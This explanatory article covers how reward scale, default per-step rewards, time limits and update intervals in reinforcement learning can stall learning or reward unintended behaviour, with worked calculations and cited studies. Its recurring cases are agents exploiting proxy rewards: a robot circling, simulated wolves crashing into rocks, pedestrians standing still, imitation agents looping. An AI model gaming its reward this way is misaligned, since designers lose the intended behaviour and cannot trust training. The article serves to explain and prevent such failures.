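# Reward scale, default rewards and update intervals in reinforcement learning: how they impair learning and invite exploitation

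## Rewards, returns and the three settings chosen by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chat assistants.

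Designing a reward means choosing some numbers by hand, with little guidance from the task itself. The reward scale is the factor that multiplies all the rewards, or one component of them. The default reward is what the agent gets when no specific event sets the reward, as on an ordinary step, after an episode has ended, or for an output that nobody can grade. Update intervals set how often the agent acts, how often its learning targets change, and how often a learned reward gets fresh training data. A bad value for any of these can keep the agent from learning, or can give the most reward to behaviour that nobody wanted. Most of the reasons can be shown with short calculations, which need a few definitions first.

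### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot is in a corridor, three steps from the door it should go through. The robot's position is the state, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Going through the door earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task), so the state beyond the door is called a terminal state. Every other step earns 0. The robot might go straight to the door in three steps, take a six-step detour to it, or circle in the corridor forever.

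Training pushes the agent towards a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9, going straight has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, the detour has 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, and circling has 0. An optimal policy, which here means going straight, has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every starting state.

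The robot does not know these returns in advance, so it keeps value estimates, which are predictions of the return from a state, or from an action in a state, and corrects them with experience. Many algorithms do this by bootstrapping. They add the reward just received to γ times the current estimate for the next state, and move the old estimate towards that sum, called the target. Under the best policy, the true values are 10 one step from the door, 9 two steps away and 8.1 at the start. If the robot moves from two steps away to one step away, and its estimate there is already 10, the target for its old position is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn before the episode ends, but an error in one estimate can spread to the estimates for neighbouring states.

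### Multiplying all rewards

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by 5. Each term of the return is then multiplied by 5, so the three returns become 40.5, 29.5 and 0, in the same order as before. In any task, multiplying every reward by a positive constant k changes the return G to kG and multiplies each policy's expected return by k, so the best policy stays best. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this from the linearity of expectation. Multiplying only one component, such as a penalty for bumping into walls, changes how many bumps a delivery is worth and may change which policy is best.

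The guarantee also covers only the optimum, which an agent still has to reach by learning. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, note that for one common family of algorithms, multiplying the rewards by k leaves the updates unchanged only if the designer also divides the learning rate, the size of each correction, by k. Designers who reuse one learning rate across tasks do not make this adjustment, and tasks can differ enormously. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, found that an agent's losses (the error terms that drive learning) on 57 Atari video games could differ by ten orders of magnitude between games and also shifted substantially during training.

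### Adding a constant to every step

Now let the designer leave the original rewards alone and add a default reward b to every step. Over an episode of T steps this contributes

b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(T−1)b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

to the return. (To get the right-hand side, multiply the sum by γ and subtract the result from the original; everything cancels except b − γ^T b.) If γ = 1, the contribution is simply bT.

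A policy can influence only T in this formula. If every episode has the same length, all policies get the same addition, so their ranking doesn't change. The same is true of tasks that never end, where the addition is b/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. Sun and colleagues use this endless version of the formula when they state that a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition that a constant is harmless if, from each state, all possible continuations have the same length. The corridor violates this condition because the robot can finish after three steps, after six, or never.

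| Policy | Steps | Original return | All rewards × 5 | +1 on every step | +2 on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | 3 | 8.1 | 40.5 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
| Detour | 6 | 5.9 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 15.3 |
| Circling | no end | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A default reward of 1 narrows the gaps, and a default reward of 2 turns the ranking upside down. To find where it flips, write the return of a policy that reaches the door at step T as

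b/(1 − γ) + γ^(T−1) × [10 − bγ/(1 − γ)].

The first term is what the robot would collect by circling forever. The bracket is the reward for the door minus the future default rewards that the robot gives up by leaving. The robot should leave as soon as possible if the bracket is positive and stay if it is negative. With γ = 0.9, the bracket is 10 − 9b, so the best choice changes when b is about 1.11, roughly a ninth of the reward for the door. With γ = 0.99, it changes at about 0.10, or a hundredth of that reward. A more far-sighted agent is thus much more sensitive to a small default reward.

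Knox and colleagues give a starker example, without discounting. In a grid world, the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. If the reward per step is raised to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. A negative constant favours ending the episode early, even in a bad outcome if one is near enough, as when a simulated wolf learned to crash rather than hunt.

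The corridor can be repaired without removing the default reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) shows which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Besides multiplying the reward by a positive constant, the only such change is to add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each transition, where Φ can be any function of the state. In a task that never ends, adding a constant b has this form, with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. Episodic tasks need one more condition, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out: the potential term left at the end of the episode must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting Φ to 0 in terminal states ensures this. In the corridor, that means adding an extra reward of bγ/(1 − γ) at the door. For b = 2 this is 18, which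 equals the discounted future reward that the robot gives up by leaving. The three returns then become 28.1, 25.9 and 20, each 20 more than the original.

The usual convention, by contrast, is that the agent receives zero reward after a terminal state. Zero is still a design choice, because its effect depends on the rewards the agent would otherwise receive. Ending the episode lowers the agent's return if ordinary steps give a reward of +2 and raises it if they give −2.

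This becomes awkward when the designer infers the rewards from human judgements instead of writing them. Usually, people compare two short segments of behaviour of equal length, and the learner fits a reward function whose totals explain their choices. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount, so, as Knox and colleagues point out, no number of such comparisons can reveal the right constant. Yet in a task with endings, the constant may determine whether the agent should try to finish. They report that in their episodic grid worlds the standard approach performed catastrophically badly without a correction, with both simulated and human preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which treats every episode as continuing forever after its end with a reward of 0 at each step.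 This gives the learner a fixed point from which to measure the other rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward can change how the agent learns even when it doesn't change the best policy. An untrained neural network tends to output values near 0. If γ = 0.99 and 0.1 is subtracted from every reward in an endless task, all true values fall by 10, so the network's first estimates are about 10 too high. When the agent tries an action, its estimate for that action drops towards the true value, and untried actions look better by comparison. In a maze where only the far corner gave a reward of +1, Sun and colleagues found that a negative shift sped up learning considerably and outperformed a standard method that rewards the agent for visiting rare states. A positive shift makes untried actions look worse than they are, which they found useful when an agent has to learn from a fixed log of past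 behaviour and cannot test its guesses. Schaul and colleagues point out that a constant in the reward also forces the agent to predict how long the episode will last, and if the constant is large, this prediction can dominate everything else it has to learn.

### A fixed term beside the reward

Multiplying the reward was harmless because it applied to everything the agent maximised. In much current training, the objective also includes a term whose size does not change when the designer rescales the reward.

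The main example comes from language models. Developers take a model that already writes reasonable text, keep a frozen copy as the reference, and train the model to produce answers with high scores. To stop it from drifting too far they subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference model. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for the answer and the reference probability. For a given prompt, training therefore maximises

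(expected score) − β × (KL divergence from the reference).

The best solution has a simple form. It gives an answer y a probability proportional to

(reference probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the score of the answer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Call this distribution π\*, and let Z be the sum of the products over all answers, by which one divides to make the probabilities add up to 1. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of the candidate from π\*. The candidate has no influence on log Z. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the candidate is π\* itself. The result is older than its use in language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov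 in 2007, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and their scores differ by 2, then with β = 1 the trained model at its optimum gives the better answer e² times as often, or about 7 to 1, so the worse answer still appears in roughly one reply out of eight. Multiplying the scores by 5 widens the gap to 10 and raises the odds to e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the worse answer almost never appears. Dividing β by 5 instead would have the same effect, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on β, and a developer who replaces the scoring model while keeping β may change that strength unintentionally.

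Adding a constant to the score of every complete answer has no effect here, because it multiplies each product by the same factor, which dividing by Z removes. A constant added for each word would not cancel, since answers differ in length.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same objective to scores learned from human preferences and to automatic checks of correctness, with only the source of r differing. It also notes that the algorithms in use optimise approximations of this objective, so the odds above describe what training aims at, and a real run may stop well short of them. The dependence on scale is quite general. Knox and colleagues note that it also arises when fitting reward functions, because if the loss includes other terms, rescaling the reward may disturb the balance with them.

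### Rewards without a ceiling

"Unbounded reward" covers two situations that need different remedies. In the first, a single score has no upper limit. This is true of the reward models used for language models, which are networks trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs, unless something limits their scores. In the second, each reward is modest, but the agent can collect it repeatedly, so the total has no upper limit. Capping single rewards would not solve this second problem, which affects the robot that earns +2 for every step in the corridor.

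For single scores, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how a ceiling on the score limits what training can do. Suppose the reference model gives some strange answer a probability of one in a million. Producing that answer every time incurs a penalty of β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 for β = 1, and this is the largest penalty that favouring this one answer can incur. With β = 1, if the answer's score exceeds all the others by 13.8, the optimal trained model produces it half the time. If the gap is 20, the odds in its favour are nearly 500 to 1. Without a ceiling on the score, a gap large enough to have this effect is possible at any β. If the scores can only be 0 or 1, then with β = 1 training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most e, or about 2.7. A small enough β would remove this protection.

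Repeated rewards have a limit if the designer uses discounting. When every reward lies between −R and R, no return can be larger in size than

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ),

and so no true value can be either. Strictly speaking, then, a discounted total always has a ceiling when the single rewards have one. This is less reassuring than it sounds. With γ = 0.99 an endless supply of +1 is worth 100, and a designer who thought of 10 as a generous reward for finishing has been outbid tenfold. Without discounting there is no limit at all.

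The bound can also be used to test value estimates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained many variants of a standard agent on 57 Atari games, with rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1 and γ = 0.99. No true value could exceed 100 in magnitude under these settings, so they classed any larger estimate as an error, which they called soft divergence. It occurred in 61% of the runs with the plainest version of the learning rule. Estimates often exceeded a million but then typically came back below 100, and they never grew large enough to cause a numerical failure. An estimate within the bound can still be badly wrong, because the values an agent can attain are usually far below it.

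### Three different intervals

The decision interval is the time in the environment between two actions of the agent. If the corridor robot decides twice as often and covers half the distance each time, going straight to the door takes six steps, and its return drops from 8.1 to 5.9, although the robot moves exactly as before. It also collects any default reward twice as often. Schaul and colleagues therefore class changing the time resolution as a non-neutral operation, even when the total reward stays the same. They mention that this commonly happens through action repeats, where the agent's choice stays in force for several frames of a game. The designer can undo the effect by adjusting γ and the rewards per step, but this doesn't happen automatically.

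The target-network interval does not change the task. It is part of the bootstrapping described earlier, in which the network being trained also supplies part of its own target. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain the danger with a known two-state example. A single adjustable weight w determines both value estimates, which are w for the first state and 2w for the state that follows it. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. If the agent keeps updating only the first state, the target is γ × 2w, and each update changes w by an amount proportional to (2γ − 1)w. When γ is above one half, this pushes w further from 0, which moves the target further from 0 as well, and the estimates grow without limit.

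To dampen this, designers compute the targets with a frozen copy of the network and update the copy from the live network after a set number of learning steps, called the target-network interval. In the two-state example, the frozen copy only slows the growth. In the Atari experiments, which used deep networks, the variants that took their targets from a frozen copy were the most stable.

The reward-model refresh interval is the amount of policy training that developers allow before they retrain the reward model on new data. It exists only where the reward is learned. A reward model is trained on judgements of a particular set of outputs. As policy training proceeds, the outputs change, and the model has to score kinds of text or behaviour that nobody judged for its training data. Unlike refreshing the target network, retraining the reward model changes the quantity that the agent is maximising.

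Advice to "update more often" therefore means different things for different intervals. Shortening the decision interval changes the task and its returns. Shortening the target-network interval leaves the task the same but makes the targets less steady. Shortening the reward-model refresh interval requires collecting more judgements and changes the goal more often.

### Failing to learn and learning the wrong thing

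Suppose an engineer looks into the corridor after training and finds the robot going round in circles. There are two quite different explanations.

If the default reward is 0, the robot may earn 0 when it could have earned 8.1, either because it has never found the door or because its value estimates are too inaccurate to lead it there. This is a failure to learn, because the agent does badly as measured by the reward it was trained on. Better exploration, a different learning rate or steadier targets may help, and the reward doesn't need to change.

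The default reward might instead be 2. The robot then earns 20 by circling and 13.5 by going straight to the door, so circling is the best policy under these rewards. The reward computed in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants, and here the policy that maximizes it is not the one the designer wants. Raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the designer's aim is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. Better exploration or a more capable algorithm would only lead the robot to circle sooner, so the designer has to change the rewards.

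A reasonable first check is to compute the return of the intended behaviour, by hand or from a demonstration, and compare it with the agent's return. If the agent's return is lower, it has not learned the task as written. If it gets a higher return by doing something else, the task was written wrongly. This comparison is easy in a corridor but harder for a language model with a learned score, because developers often cannot say what the intended response would score until somebody has written it. The two faults can also occur together. An agent that has not yet found the door may settle for the best policy it knows, and if the default reward is a penalty on each step, that policy may be to end the episode quickly and harmfully. Its return is then lower than that of the intended behaviour, which points to a failure to learn, but the default reward made the harmful ending attractive.

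## A time penalty that made crashing the better choice

In March 2021 a game with a penalty of this kind went viral on the Chinese internet. Its designers were training a program to steer wolves around a small world of sheep and rocks. A wolf received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock, which killed it, and −0.1 for each second it took to make a catch. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of researcher Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, reports that the wolves got worse at catching sheep over 20,000 training iterations. They had learned that running into a rock lost them fewer points than chasing a sheep and failing. Many people on the social network Weibo recognised their own burnout in the wolves. One likened the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never come, and the rock to giving up on overtime.

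Some commenters blamed the rewards, but one of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said in a video that the main fault was too little training. The wolves improved once the team trained them for more iterations, and they eventually learned to catch sheep.

### When a chase beats a crash

Suppose that a game lasts at most 20 seconds and that a wolf can reach the nearest rock in 2. These two figures are assumptions, while the three rewards are the real ones. Without discounting, a crash returns −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. A wolf that chases sheep for the full 20 seconds loses 2 points to the time penalty and gains 10 if it makes a catch. If it does so with probability p, its expected return is 10p − 2. Chasing is therefore better only if

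10p − 2 > −1.2, that is, if p > 8%.

(This charges a successful wolf for all 20 seconds. If catches came after 10 seconds on average, the threshold would be about 7%.)

Under these assumptions, a beginner that catches a sheep in 2% of its chases averages −1.8 points and does better to crash, which gives −1.2. A skilled wolf that succeeds in 90% of its chases averages 7. When ChinAI's *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality* first mentioned the story, it said that hitting the rock "somehow gave more points than not catching any sheep", an outcome that gives −2 here.

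So Sdust had a point. A wolf that could hunt as intended would have earned a higher return than the crashing wolf did, so by the check at the end of the previous section, this was a failure to learn.

Lack of training does not explain why the wolves got worse, though. While p is below 8%, a wolf raises its return by crashing more often, which leaves it fewer games in which to practise hunting. Small improvements in hunting don't make chasing the better choice, because raising p from 2% to 5% lifts the return of a chase from −1.8 to −1.5, which is still worse than a crash. More training then helps only if p passes 8% before the wolf has almost stopped chasing. This happened with Sdust's wolves, but the rewards didn't guarantee it.

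The threshold also depends on the time limit, which a designer may not think of as part of the reward at all.

| Time limit | Crash after 2 seconds | Failed chase | Chasing is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | −1.2 | −1 | 0 (always better) |
| 20 s | −1.2 | −2 | 8% |
| 40 s | −1.2 | −4 | 28% |
| 60 s | −1.2 | −6 | 48% |

A longer game gives the wolf more time to make a catch, so p would rise as well. But p may not rise nearly enough for a beginner that rarely catches anything.

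### Why designers penalise time

Dropping the time penalty would have removed the incentive to crash, because a crash would return −1 and a chase would return 10p, which is never negative. But designers have a good reason to penalise time even when they don't need the agent to hurry, because the penalty can make learning much faster.

The classic result comes from Koenig and Simmons (1993), *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for every action in every state, on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal and its actions have predictable effects. They compared two reward schemes. Under goal reward, the agent gets +1 on reaching the goal and 0 on the way. Under action penalty, it gets −1 for every step until it arrives. The shortest path is the best policy under both schemes, but if all the value estimates start at 0,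 learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under goal reward, while under action penalty it is at most on the order of |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

A path of 20 states illustrates why the two reward schemes differ. Each state has two actions, one that moves the agent a step forward and one that sends it back to the start. Under goal reward, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so it chooses at random. It needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about two million steps on average. Under action penalty, untried actions look better than tried ones, as with the negative shift in Sun and colleagues' maze, so the agent works through them systematically. The upper bound on the steps it needs is then of the order of 2 × 20² = 800.

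Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial value estimates also makes these tasks tractable. Estimates that start too high lead the agent to try new actions, just as a penalty does. This is attractive to a designer worried about wolves crashing, because it leaves the rewards unchanged. It is harder to do with a neural network, where correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

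Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states, with the agent starting at the left end, the goal at the right end and γ = 0.95. They also computed the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When the gap is small, a slight error in the value estimates can make the agent choose the wrong action. The gap was 0.0024 under goal reward, 0.0485 under action penalty, and 0.0509 when they combined a goal reward of +1 with a penalty of −1 per step. The agent learned at similar speeds under the two versions with a penalty, and faster than under goal reward alone.

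These figures follow from the discount factor of 0.95. At the left end, a wrong move wastes one step, and the goal is 59 steps away. A reward of 1 at that distance is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485, and a delay of one step reduces it by 5%, or 0.0024. Under action penalty, the same delay adds one more −1 at the end of the journey, which lowers the return by the full 0.0485. The gap between the right and wrong moves is 20 times as large under the penalty because an endless series of −1 is worth −20 at this discount factor, so ending the episode works like a reward of 20.

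In the chain, the agent can stop the step penalties only by reaching the goal. The wolf could also stop them by crashing into the nearest rock. A step penalty is therefore useful when an episode can end only at the goal, but dangerous when failure also ends the episode.

Sowerby and colleagues also tested this second kind of task, using a well-known textbook grid where an episode can end at a goal or in a lava pit and the agent slips sideways on a fifth of its moves. The original rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. They computed new rewards designed to make the right actions stand out and to require less looking ahead. These were −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1, so the step penalty shrank to a little over half its size while the lava penalty stayed the same. With the new rewards, the agent's preferred action was the right one on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with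 83,666 under the original ones. The goal reward changed as well, so the gain can't be attributed to the step penalty alone.

For some robots, reaching the goal matters much more than reaching it quickly. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied the choice between goal reward and action penalty for robots that may fall on staircases or steep slopes. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the designer does not discount it, the robot's expected return is its probability of reaching the goal. The robot then gains nothing by falling, but it has no reason to hurry, and the reward does not help it explore.

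### Standing still to save energy

An agent that cannot end the episode early may respond to the same pressure by doing nothing. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to walk the way people do. People tend to walk at a pace that saves energy, so an obvious choice of reward is the energy used, with a minus sign. In their basic model, a person walking at speed v uses

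e_s + e_w v²

per second and per kilogram of body weight, with typical values of 2.23 for e_s and 1.26 for e_w. The first term accrues even at rest, so it acts as a time penalty. Only reaching the goal puts an end to it before the time limit.

A pedestrian uses the least energy over a given distance by walking at √(e_s/e_w), or about 1.3 metres per second. At that speed the two terms are equal, so walking uses twice as much energy per second as standing. Walking to the goal therefore saves energy only if the episode would otherwise last more than twice as long as the walk. Episodes lasted at most 20 seconds, so without discounting or other rewards, a pedestrian more than a 10-second walk from its goal would do better to stand still.

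Discounting shifts the balance further towards standing still, because the penalty for walking comes early and the penalties it avoids come late. If γ = 0.99 applies to each tenth-of-a-second step in their simulation, standing still forever incurs the same total penalty as 100 undiscounted steps at rest. A 10-second walk incurs the same penalty as 127 such steps. At this walking speed, standing still incurs a smaller penalty than any walk of more than about 7 seconds, however long the episode lasts.

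An agent early in training may also learn to stand still for another reason, similar to the wolf's. At first it moves at random and doesn't reach the goal, so it receives the full time penalty plus a penalty for the energy it uses to move. It hasn't yet learned how to shorten the episode, but it can use less energy by slowing down, and eventually it stops.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the energy reward in five scenes, including a corridor and a narrow opening in a wall. They scored agents by energy use plus a penalty for not finishing, so lower scores are better. When the reward included a bonus for arriving but nothing for getting closer to the goal, average scores ranged from 451 to 463, which corresponds to standing still. Their main method first taught agents to navigate, then switched to an energy reward with a term for approaching the goal. It gave scores between 58 and 111.

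To separate lack of skill from bad incentives, they took agents that had already learned to walk to their goals under another reward and trained them on energy use alone. With γ = 1, the agents kept walking and did as well as under the main method, but with γ = 0.99 they rapidly went back to standing still. The agents that stopped already knew how to walk, so more practice could not have helped. Sdust's remedy worked because hunting was the best policy for a skilled wolf, whereas here further training made skilled pedestrians stop walking.

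### Charging for an unfinished task

If giving up is too attractive to an agent, the designer can penalise it. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) works out how large the penalty must be for an agent that helps to optimise designs, such as the position of an antenna. An accurate but slow simulator can evaluate a design. At each step, the agent decides whether to call the simulator and use the new data to retrain a fast approximation, or to rely on the approximation it has. Each call earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. An episode ends when the design reaches a target quality, after 1,000 steps, or when the agent has made L calls, where L was 50 in most of the tasks.

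With these rewards alone, the agent could get the highest possible return, 0, by never calling the simulator and never finishing a design. The charge should make any unfinished episode worse than any finished one. There is no discounting, so a finished episode with l calls returns −l, and the worst possible one returns −L. It is enough if every unfinished episode returns −L − 1. An agent that stops after l calls already has −l, so the charge P must satisfy

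−l + P = −L − 1, which gives P = −(L − l) − 1.

With L = 50, an agent that never called the simulator gets a penalty of 51, one that made 20 calls gets 31, and one that used its whole budget gets 1. All three end with a total reward of −51. Agents trained this way needed 7 or 8 calls on average for the antenna task, compared with 23 for an earlier method.

The wolf's rewards already made every catch better than every failure, since even a catch in the last second returns +8 and every failure returns a negative total. The wolves still crashed, because an early failure lost less than a late one. The formula would help by giving all failures the same total, which removes the advantage of failing early. Suppose a crash at second t incurs the time penalty for the remaining 20 − t seconds as well as the usual 1-point penalty. Every crash then returns −3, while a chase returns 10p − 2, which is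 higher even if the wolf never catches anything.

The formula ranks single episodes, but the agent maximises an average over many. With L = 50, an agent that always finishes but needs all 50 calls averages −50, while one that finishes in 5 calls half the time and fails otherwise averages −28. A designer who cares mostly about finishing would therefore need a larger penalty for failure. All failures also give the same return, so an agent that has never succeeded can't learn from it which attempts came closer.

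Kwiatkowski and colleagues used penalties that do depend on how close the agent came to its goal. In one version, a pedestrian that has not arrived by the end receives a penalty equal to the energy it would need to walk the remaining distance in a straight line at the ideal speed. This underestimates the energy needed to get through a crowd, so an agent may gain by walking up to a dense spot and stopping there. In an experiment without the term for approaching the goal, agents did exploit the penalty, by drifting slowly towards their goals and accepting the low final penalty for the distance left.

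The other version bases the estimate on the agent's own average speed towards the goal, so slower agents get a larger penalty. But an agent that has hardly moved would get an enormous penalty, which destabilises training, and one that has moved away from its goal would get a negative penalty, in effect a reward. Using a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second in the calculation prevents both problems.

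### More time or an easier start

For the pedestrians, a longer time limit increases the total penalty for standing still. The energy figures imply that the limit has to be more than twice as long as the walk. Kwiatkowski and colleagues regard this as inefficient, because longer episodes slow the collection of training data. They add that in a crowd it is hard to predict how long the best route will take. With discounting, even an unlimited episode may not be enough, as the 7-second calculation showed. For the wolf, a longer limit can do harm, because it increases the total penalty for a failed chase while the penalty for a crash stays the same.

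Another approach is to start with an easier task. If the wolf started next to slow sheep and caught 30% of them, a chase would return +1 on average, which is better than crashing into the rock. The designer could then move the sheep further away and speed them up, as long as the catch rate stayed above the threshold at each stage. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest the same for pedestrians, with short distances and no obstacles at first. This only helps when the agent avoids the task because it isn't yet good at it. If standing still is the best policy under the rewards, even a skilled agent can learn to stand still, as the pedestrians that had already learned to walk did.

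The main method used a simpler reward at the start and left the scenes unchanged. For the first 200 training steps, the agents were rewarded for approaching the goal and penalised for walking too fast. Energy use was added to the reward after that. This two-stage training gave the best results in four of the five scenes. In the fifth, the agents had to let a moving obstacle pass, but they learned to rush in front of it during the first stage and kept doing so in the second. Their average score was 111. Agents trained from the beginning with both the energy reward and the term for approaching the goal learned to wait or to pass behind the obstacle, and their average score was 85.

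## The reward assumed after an episode ends: imitation learning

In imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, the learned reward can contain a time penalty like the one the wolf's designers chose, or a bonus for staying alive, without anyone intending it. This happens because the reward after a terminal state is conventionally zero, which favours carrying on if the learned reward is positive and ending the episode early if it is negative.

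### Turning a classifier into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains two networks together, the agent's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator takes a single step (a state and the action chosen there) from either the expert's demonstrations or the agent's own attempts, and outputs D, the estimated probability that the step is the expert's. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent is rewarded for behaving like the expert. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour, so the reward keeps changing too.

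Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. These are three common ones, with natural logarithms:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D, always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank steps in the same order, but they differ in what the agent gains or loses by taking one more step. This difference matters as soon as the agent can influence when the episode ends. The first formula gives a small positive reward even for an obviously wrong step, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. The second encourages it to end the episode early, because even a perfect step gets a small negative reward. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these effects survival bias and termination bias in *Addressing reward bias in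 Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*.

### A loop that returns more than the expert's route

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates survival bias in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can also step back from 2 to 1. Suppose it does this once, so its route is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal, and the discriminator has been fully trained to distinguish this route from the expert's.

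The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D = 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so D = (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 for that step. With the always-positive formula and the base-10 logarithms that the paper uses, the rewards are 0.301, 0.477 and 0. For γ = 0.99 the returns are

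expert's route: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77

looping route: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06.

(Natural logarithms would multiply all these numbers by 2.3 and leave their order unchanged.) The discriminator correctly classifies the step back and gives it the lowest possible reward, which is 0, but the step back lets the agent collect the 0.301 again. With these rewards, the expert's route would have the higher return only if γ were below about 0.73.

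In real training the discriminator would adapt to the loop, so the example doesn't show how the agent would behave at the end of training. But an agent that copied the expert perfectly could still earn more by deviating. Jena and colleagues consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R for every expert step and 0 for every other step. An agent one step from the goal earns R by finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong step and a right one, it earns γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ exceeds 0.618 and about 50R at γ = 0.99.

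Rewards learned in other ways have the same weakness. For example, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an Atari agent waited at the top of a ladder because finishing the level would have ended the game.

### What the sign achieves without demonstrations

In some tasks, survival bias looks like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that D was 0.5 for every step, which made the reward a positive constant. They used this reward to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly to predict the expert's actions.

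The same formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. The agent had 600 human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality. In these tasks, success ended the episode, so the agent received no more positive rewards.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed the pattern in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes could end early, and longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared once they corrected for how episodes ended. They concluded that the sign of the reward, rather than imitation, had driven much of the learning.

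The reward's sign can also change during training. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses a discriminator-based reward to train simulated drivers, whose episodes end if they collide or leave the road. As the discriminator becomes more accurate, it gives the drivers' steps lower rewards, so they lose less reward by crashing. The paper therefore adds an offset that keeps the average reward at a chosen target. The incentive to survive then no longer depends on the discriminator's accuracy, but someone has to choose the target, which is another default reward.

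For manipulation tasks that end only on success, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite correction, subtracting the maximum reward so that every step has a negative reward. Like the step penalties in the previous section, this is safe only if failure cannot also end the episode.

### Learning a reward for the time after the end

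Kostrikov and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such knowledge of the task. In theory, an agent that finishes an episode enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns the reward for this state instead of assuming it is zero. DAC adds the absorbing state to the end of the expert's and the agent's episodes and marks it with an extra input to the networks. The discriminator then scores it like any other state. If the learned reward there is r_a, reaching the end adds γr_a/(1 − γ) to the return from the final step, or 99r_a at γ = 0.99.

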